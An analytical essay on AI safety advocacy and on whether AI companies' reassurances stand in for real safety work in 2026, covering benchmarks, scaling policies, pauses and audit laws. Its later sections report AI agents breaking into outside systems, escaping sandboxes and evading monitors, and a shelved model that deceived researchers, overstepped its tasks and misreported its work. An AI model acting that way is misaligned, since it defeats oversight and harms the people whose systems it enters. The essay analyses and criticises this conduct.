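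The public defender for the man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's CEO says he was having a mental health crisis and had no desire to harm anyone, and his parents described recent mental health problems. She called the case a property crime at best, while an FBI agent called the attack planned and targeted, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). These accounts conflict about his intent, but a person can be mentally ill and also sincerely fear extinction.

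Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer". Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* might have played a part in the attack, though he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed irresponsible talk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for people outside a subculture) suggested that such an attack may have been foreseeable once the safety field had raised the alarm without building a broad movement to turn people's anger into politics.

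None of this is established. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone and have not attacked anybody, so the belief alone can't explain the crime, although it may have contributed. Transformer's theory also fits the known facts poorly. Moreno-Gama reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server over about two years, and his lawyer says he had publicly argued for peaceful measures. If so, he already had a political outlet. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, and anyone else who warns of extinction has good reason to do the same.

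### Finding other people to make the case

Transformer makes a better argument for widening the movement, one that doesn't depend on the attack. For years, safety researchers mostly talked to each other, to executives and to officials. When campaigners marched on Anthropic's office in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people turned up, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and the groups that have organised by then will shape it.

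John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. He pictures a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT. Sherman would start with whichever of these bothers them. His main worry is extinction, and he calls the other subjects "side roads" to it.

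The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the field would lose its focus by taking up other causes. He fears an "omnicause", a movement that adopts everybody's grievances and drops its concern about extinction when it has to negotiate. Popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, may also be poor policy. In his view, the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular movement could damage both.

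Transformer replies that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so the issue may need a coalition to get on the agenda at all. This answers Leicht's first worry better than his second, because a cause with little public support has few votes to lose but can still lose the trust of officials who listen to its experts.

Sherman's case shows how that could happen. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language. Many social media users outside the field cheered the attack on Altman's home, and a movement that recruited widely would include some people who talk like that.

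AI safety could also become partisan. A comment under Transformer's article warns that many of its strategies would make AI safety one more left-wing cause, even though the populist right has its own reasons to fear mass unemployment and extinction. *The current AI strategic landscape* offers a sensible rule for a politically mixed movement, that nobody should have to fake their politics. Its author has "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and equally little in making conservatives act like leftists.

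### Saying what one believes

Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, thinks the advocates are the problem. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

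Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem in plain words. This is different from being rude, and it doesn't require certainty. One of his examples of cowardice is a speaker whose pressing worry is superintelligence but who talks about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, because everyone can agree that this would be bad. The same words would be fine from someone who mainly fears bioweapons.

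Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters to say openly that AI threatens human extinction, but they didn't. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thinks it was natural for politicians to treat the bill as red tape for a normal industry, because people who expect human extinction would usually ask for more than annual reports.

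A critic in the comments replied that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack and would not have won over the companies and investors who lobbied against it. Soares partly agreed, and recalled expecting the franker bill to be less likely to pass, but better for public debate and more useful if it passed. Following his advice may therefore sometimes mean losing a law now to have a better argument later, and a legislator could reasonably decline to do that.

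Soares's newer evidence was the reaction to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for a book with that title, but people who dislike a book rarely endorse it. Soares also reports that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would endorse it publicly, apparently because they still thought it was politically risky to speak plainly about extinction.

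Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, describes a campaign he designed, in which the advocacy group ControlAI briefed lawmakers on extinction risk. Experts had warned him that the subject was too outlandish, but 112 of the more than 150 British lawmakers ControlAI briefed backed the campaign. He thinks most politicians have never heard the argument, so advocates who worry about seeming respectable are solving the wrong problem. The campaign had no comparison group that heard a milder briefing, and lending a name to a campaign is a much smaller commitment than voting for a strict law. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians won't listen to talk of extinction.

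Anna Salamon offers a different reason for plain speech, which is that managing PR harms the speaker. In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), an essay that isn't about AI, she describes managing PR as guessing which words will upset people and then avoiding them. Because this approach has no fixed standard, the most easily offended listener sets the limits, and the speaker gradually stops saying anything. Someone who protects their honour instead picks a standard and tries to be known for keeping it. A testing institute might, for example, resolve to report every dangerous result, and would then not need to consider how each one will look.

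A public relations professional objected in the comments that the British professional body defines the job as looking after reputation, which it describes as the result of what an organisation does, what it says and what others say about it. By that definition, Salamon is criticising only bad PR. Another reader pointed out that honour also depends on other people's standards. Both are right, but neither point removes the danger she describes. Helping a researcher explain a finding clearly is different from helping decide whether to report it. Salamon gives no data, though, and it would be useful to know how often concern for PR has changed what safety researchers publish.

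Plain speaking also leaves things out. One commenter put the risk of disaster at about 25% and could not honestly say "this should stop" without explaining how, because some ways of stopping could make matters worse. He compared such a demand to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime and got something they had not wanted. If everyone took Soares's advice, the public would hear researchers give very different probabilities and remedies, which would be an accurate picture of the field but hard to campaign on.

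### One warning in four versions

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AI causes human extinction this century. She wants a law that makes companies submit their most powerful models to independent testing before using them, even internally. She also expects AI to eliminate many jobs, though this worries her much less. The messages below show how she could follow each school of advice.

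| Advice | Message |
|---|---|
| Make it respectable | "We don't run power stations on software that nobody outside the company has checked. AI models have faults that their own developers can't find. Independent engineers should test them first." |
| Start close to home | "AI companies say their next models could do your job, and you have had no say in it. Tell Congress to make them pass independent tests." |
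| Find another speaker | A nurse says: "My ward depends on computers. In July, AI agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody had asked them to. I want someone independent to test these models before they get near my hospital." |
| Say what you believe | "I think there is about a one-in-four chance that AI kills everyone this century. Many experts put it much lower. Companies don't know how to control what they are trying to build. Independent tests won't be enough, but they would be a start." |

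The respectable version leads naturally to the law she wants, and a minister could read it out unchanged. But it leaves out the possibility that a model might work against the people testing it. Someone who heard only this version might think a checklist would be enough, and would be puzzled when she later asked for much more.

The message about jobs would reach people who never think about extinction. Each sentence in it could be true, but together they would falsely suggest that testing protects the listener's job. A model that passes every safety test could still replace workers, and companies might adopt it faster because it had passed.

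The nurse ties the danger to a real event and a place that listeners know. She doesn't mention extinction, but she isn't hiding anything if it doesn't worry her. The words have to be her own, though, because if the researcher wrote them and then found a nurse to read them, the message would present a campaign's view as an ordinary citizen's.

The plain version is the only one that gives the researcher's actual reason or prepares people for her to ask for more later. Some people will stop listening at "kills everyone". "One in four" may mislead the others, because it sounds like a measurement but is only her judgement.

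### When does emphasis become misleading?

Nobody can say everything, so choosing what to stress isn't dishonest in itself. A doctor might talk to a smoker about breathlessness rather than cancer because the patient cares about climbing the stairs. This is fair even if cancer is the doctor's main worry, because quitting smoking also helps with breathing.

The researcher can apply the same test. If she campaigned for retraining or better unemployment benefits, she could talk only about jobs without misleading anyone, even if she was worried about extinction. Her message in the table fails the test because she used jobs to argue for a law that does nothing for them.

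A pause in AI development is a harder case. A worker would have reason to support it because it would delay job losses. A safety researcher would also support it, but only until someone could show that the systems were controllable. At that point, companies could start selling reliable replacements for the same worker. The researcher knows that they disagree about when the pause should end, but the worker may not.

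It also matters whether listeners would object if they learned an advocate's main worry. One participant in the forum debates would gladly join a movement about harms that are already visible, but refuses to join one that is only about extinction because they think the arguments are wrong and feed the AI companies' hype. If that person joined over jobs and later found their name on an extinction campaign, they could fairly complain.

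*Reframing the AI Risk* comes close to this problem when it suggests discussing software faults first and introducing models that act like agents only after the audience has accepted the language. Teaching the easier idea first is fine, but it becomes manipulation when the speaker holds back the second idea because people who knew about it would have refused the first. Sherman is more open, since he tells interviewers that extinction is his primary concern, but a parent who hears him talk about chatbots at a school meeting may never have read the interviews.

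One sentence of disclosure would fix most of these cases. Soares suggests telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree about the larger danger, and that they can work together where their interests overlap. The researcher could say that her biggest fear is people losing control of AI, but that nobody needs to share it to want independent tests. She would lose some listeners, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms, so mentioning it needn't ruin a message about something else.

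The same rule applies to people whose main worry is jobs or bias. If they warn about extinction because it gets headlines, without believing in the risk, they mislead the public just as much.

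## Can reassurance take the place of safety work?

Reassurance can take the place of safety work for a company that mainly wants to reduce public pressure, but it doesn't lessen the danger to the people whom the company's AI might harm. In 2026, AI companies made comforting promises and also took costly precautions, mostly after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Why reassurance is the cheaper choice

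People who worry about AI can vote for stricter laws, oppose data centres or refuse to buy AI products. A company can relieve this pressure by making its systems less dangerous, or by persuading people that they are less dangerous. Persuasion usually costs less, and its effects are easier to see, because nobody notices the accidents that safety engineers prevent.

Suppose an AI company has $10 million to spend on engineering or advertising. Its systems have a 20% chance of causing a serious accident each year, and the public also puts the chance at 20%. Each million dollars of engineering lowers the real chance by one percentage point, but it lowers the public's estimate by only 0.2 points because people see so little of this work. Each million dollars of advertising lowers the public's estimate by 1.5 points and leaves the real chance unchanged.

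If the company spends everything on engineering, the real chance falls to 10% and the public's estimate to 18%. If it spends everything on advertising, the real chance stays at 20% and the estimate falls to 5%. A company that wants only to reduce public concern will choose advertising, and people will then think the chance is a quarter of what it really is.

Now suppose the government pays an outside auditor to measure the real chance and publish it. People's estimate is then a weighted average of the auditor's figure and the impression they would otherwise have had. If they give the auditor's figure 80% of the weight, their estimate after the advertising campaign is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.

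| The company spends $10 million on | Real chance of an accident | Public estimate, no audit | Public estimate, audit with 50% weight | Public estimate, audit with 80% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Engineering | 10% | 18% | 14% | 11.6% |

If people only half believe the auditor, advertising is still the better choice for the company. Engineering becomes the better choice once people give the auditor more than about 57% of the weight. So for engineering to be the better choice, people have to trust the auditor, and the auditor has to measure the danger itself, not just check that the company has filled in the right forms.

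A company that plans further ahead has another reason to choose engineering. It has a 67% chance of at least one serious accident within five years if it only advertises, compared with 41% if it spends the money on engineering. A disaster damages public trust much more after years of reassurance, as the British government found with mad cow disease. But managers who want to sell shares next year may not look five years ahead.

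The example assumes that calmer people will demand less safety, which is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues found only weak evidence that good news about AI lowers support for regulating it.

Some people can also judge the engineering without an auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates do this. If he is right, a company that wants to look good to well-informed recruits will do real safety work. However, his only evidence is his own experience. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. He also considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".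 If they are, companies could compete on safety and still all be unsafe.

### When smarter models get better safety scores

A company can also give a false impression of safety with accurate test results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem using benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a bigger model and present the resulting rise in safety scores as safety research.

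The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale on which the models differ most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the differences between the models. They then compared the models' order on that scale with their order on each safety benchmark, using a correlation that is 100% if the two orders are identical and zero if they are unrelated.

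Two benchmarks of "alignment with human preferences" correlated highly with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

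If Chatbot Arena is only a popularity contest and was never a safety test, companies shouldn't present a good result on it as progress in safety. A high correlation with capability means that a score would probably have improved anyway, so it is poor evidence that the company did anything extra for safety. The improvement may still be real, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents.

Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous in ways such tests miss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one could judge less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon.

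Researchers have since found that the correlation between safety scores and general capability depends heavily on the measure used. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested 20 models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether they were safe. Accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The second measure looks better by the standard of Ren and colleagues, but a model could get a perfect score on it by calling every record safe. Ren and colleagues had warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

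Small comparisons can easily mislead. Among seven models in the same paper, those that did better on this R-Judge measure tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the relationship disappeared (+0.02). A company could therefore make its model look safe without falsifying any results, by choosing a favorable benchmark or a small group of competitors.

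Safety research can still achieve things that building bigger models alone would not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adapted the 2024 study's approach to check academic claims about what AI can do. It also mentions a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which recommended eight ways to make such tests more valid.

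### AI agents in other people's systems

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of several such incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during evaluations. AI agents also reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of that activity may have been much less serious than a break-in.

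After these incidents, a company can't honestly dismiss the fear of AI agents acting outside human control as science fiction. The agents reached real systems they weren't authorised to enter, and the main evidence comes from the companies that built the agents. A spokesperson who still dismisses the fear will lose the trust of people who have read about the incidents.

The incidents were still much less serious than a full loss of control. OpenAI said it had contained the incident that led to its September pause, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI found no route that agents could "trivially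 exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult route may exist. Because OpenAI had asked the agents to escape, the exercise tested their ability to do so but didn't show whether they would try unasked.

None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. To threaten humanity, agents would have to prevent people from shutting them down, keep running without their developers' computers, and do harm on an enormous scale. Nothing publicly known about the 2026 incidents shows agents doing any of these things. The incidents should change the minds of people who thought AI would never exceed its instructions, but they should matter less to people who already expected it to and doubt the later steps towards catastrophe.

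### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The first version set out the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

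Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Concern for its image is a poor explanation, because the change brought bad headlines, and the pledge would have been little burden until Anthropic had to act on it. No law required the change, and Anthropic didn't cite any incident. The most plausible explanation is Anthropic's own, that it didn't want to stop while its competitors carried on.

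Anthropic's old pledge had reassured people for more than two years, but the company removed it when competition made keeping it look like a disadvantage. Withdrawing a promise is more honest than leaving it in place with no intention of keeping it. Still, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless.

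In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its safety policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, and some external review. The company can still change the rules at any time, and it had issued three further versions by the end of May.

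One roadmap goal shows the strengths and limits of this system. In February, Anthropic set out to build its own method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, in this case the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have clearly missed it, which makes it much better than a general promise to take safety seriously, but Anthropic also chose the goal, did the work and judged the result.

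On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model anyway. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, though the break-ins earlier in the year had given every AI company a reason to raise its standards.

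How much the delay cost Anthropic is unclear. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, and its shares then rose 8%, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it makes it harder to present the decision as a sacrifice that the market punished.

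Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes limit its choices in ways that aren't obvious from outside. The delay may well have made its next model safer, but the public can't count on another delay, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its safeguards fall behind.

### Pauses after incidents

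Incidents clearly drove the pauses at OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after the research model got onto the internet. It restarted training 11 days later, on 1 October.

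OpenAI also had its reputation to think about, since customers and politicians were watching. But the September pause had practical results too. The agents that tried to break out found previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, so people with no connection to OpenAI also benefited. Work like this makes systems safer even if a company does it partly for publicity.

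Outsiders had less chance to confirm the results. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

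Anthropic also acted after its models broke into the three organisations, and the break-ins seem the obvious cause. At the end of August, the company said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But halting evaluations also has a drawback for safety, because a company uses them to learn what its models can do. It would be best to run the same tests later in an environment that the models can't leave.

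OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, is harder to interpret. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI used gentler language, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

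Those are safety problems, but they also make a product worse. A business that buys an AI agent to prepare its accounts doesn't want one that opens other programs without permission and then misreports what it did. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to hold the model back even if nobody there had been thinking about catastrophe. This makes the decision weaker evidence that the company will give up money for safety. The overlap is also mildly encouraging, because companies won't always have to choose between safety and profit.

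OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's launch claims for Astra were mostly about efficiency, better documents and beating an Anthropic model at professional work. The best evidence that the delay had fixed the problem would be an outside test showing that the new model stays within its authorisation.

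### A voluntary accord and a state law

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

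The accord came as concern about AI safety and calls for regulation were growing, so incidents probably helped bring it about. Image also mattered, since the text says companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The day after the signing, before any new auditor could have checked anything, Mark Zuckerberg said the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended.

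The companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies also have no common auditor or testing method, so each could hire a different firm to check different things. In the invented example above, an audit changed the company's choice only when people trusted the auditor's figure. That trust would be hard to build if nobody could compare one company's audit with another's.

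The accord became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when the companies told White House officials that they would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor did a good job unless the companies publish the results.

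Under Senate Bill 315, Illinois instead requires frontier AI developers, which build the most advanced models, to have an independent auditor examine their safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The law applies to models that bring in more than $500 million a year, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Developers of these models can't drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient, the way Anthropic dropped its pledge.

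Legislators had passed this law by early June and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have caused it. Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many of them were captive to special interests (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The bill was modelled on laws in California and New York. GovAI notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's had served as a foundation for those laws, which is a good reason not to dismiss every voluntary promise as public relations. A company can withdraw its policy, but by then a legislature may have turned parts of it into law.

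Congress could still override the Illinois audits through the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed an amendment that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even if the Illinois law remains in force, an audit can show that a company follows its safety procedures without showing that the procedures are good enough.

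### Can fear make safety work worse?

People in the industry worry that frightened politicians will pass bad laws. Colorado may be an example. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have required many organisations to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. The state repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Some companies had already planned around those assessments, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) warns them that the law they prepared for will never apply.

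Colorado's experience shows that an early AI law can waste effort, but not that fear was to blame. The law was about discrimination, not loss of control, and the state rewrote it while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing. Legislators may have written a poor law, or they may have given in to pressure to change a reasonable one.

Conflicting state laws are a more general problem. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, points out that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He says such conflicts are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.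 That figure deserves little weight because it rests on the group's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). A law like the one in Illinois also spares most small businesses, because it covers only models with very high revenue.

Blocking state laws could be hasty too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal to limit state action for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His point applies equally to strict rules and to bans on rules, since both can go out of date quickly. A law that requires regular independent checks will therefore probably stay useful longer than one that lists technical requirements.

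Fear can also encourage secrecy. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and Mathur reports it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its "algorithmic secrets". This is a reasonable defense against thieves, who could steal a dangerous model and remove its safeguards. It also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage and leaves outsiders with less to examine. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, could reduce this conflict between security and outside scrutiny. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants a law to require them.

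A company might also stop looking for problems if every discovery brings bad publicity. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity because it had searched its models' records. A competitor that never checked would have nothing to announce and could look safer. To avoid rewarding companies that don't check, regulators could require all frontier developers to search their records, and punish concealment more severely than promptly reported incidents.

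### How to tell assurance from substance

Four questions help separate real safety work from reassurance: what the company spent or gave up, whether outsiders can verify the work, whether the company discloses failures, and what happens if it breaks its word. The table applies these questions to five steps that companies and governments took in 2026.

| Step | Cost | Outside verification | Disclosure of failures | Consequences for breach |
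|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised scaling policy | Staff time for goals and reports | Some external review | Risk reports, with redactions | None outside the company |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Evaluators have begun work | 18,000 security issues, described as fixed | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training | No outside confirmation reported | Software flaws and affected organisations | None |
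| White House accord | Small so far | Auditors due by 31 December | Reports to a board committee | None in law |
| Illinois audit law | A yearly audit | Independent auditor every year | Aims to increase transparency | Legally binding |

A company's sacrifice is evidence that it takes safety seriously only if a careless company would be unwilling to make the same sacrifice. A Super Bowl advertisement is expensive, but a company with unsafe products can afford one as easily as a company with safe products. Delaying a release is more convincing because it gives competitors time to catch up, but the company may have delayed for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a model that wasn't ready to sell.

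Verification depends on what auditors can see and who chooses them. A firm that examines only documents supplied by the company may miss an exploit like the one METR and Redwood found inside OpenAI's systems. An auditor who relies on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The most useful auditors would have access to the models and the people who train them, and would be free to publish criticism.

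Disclosure is most convincing when the company could have kept quiet. It is also easy to misread, because a count such as 18,000 security issues could result from unusually weak systems or an unusually thorough search. A report is more useful if it explains how the company searched, how serious the problems were, and which ones it hasn't fixed.

Consequences matter most when a promise becomes expensive to keep, as Anthropic found in February. Investors already have better protection here than the public. When Anthropic registered to sell shares, almost a third of its filing covered the risks its models could pose, according to CBS News. American companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such filings, so they have good reason to be frank. Amodei now proposes something similar for safety, with mandatory testing and a regulator that could block a company from training, using or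 releasing a model that is too dangerous.
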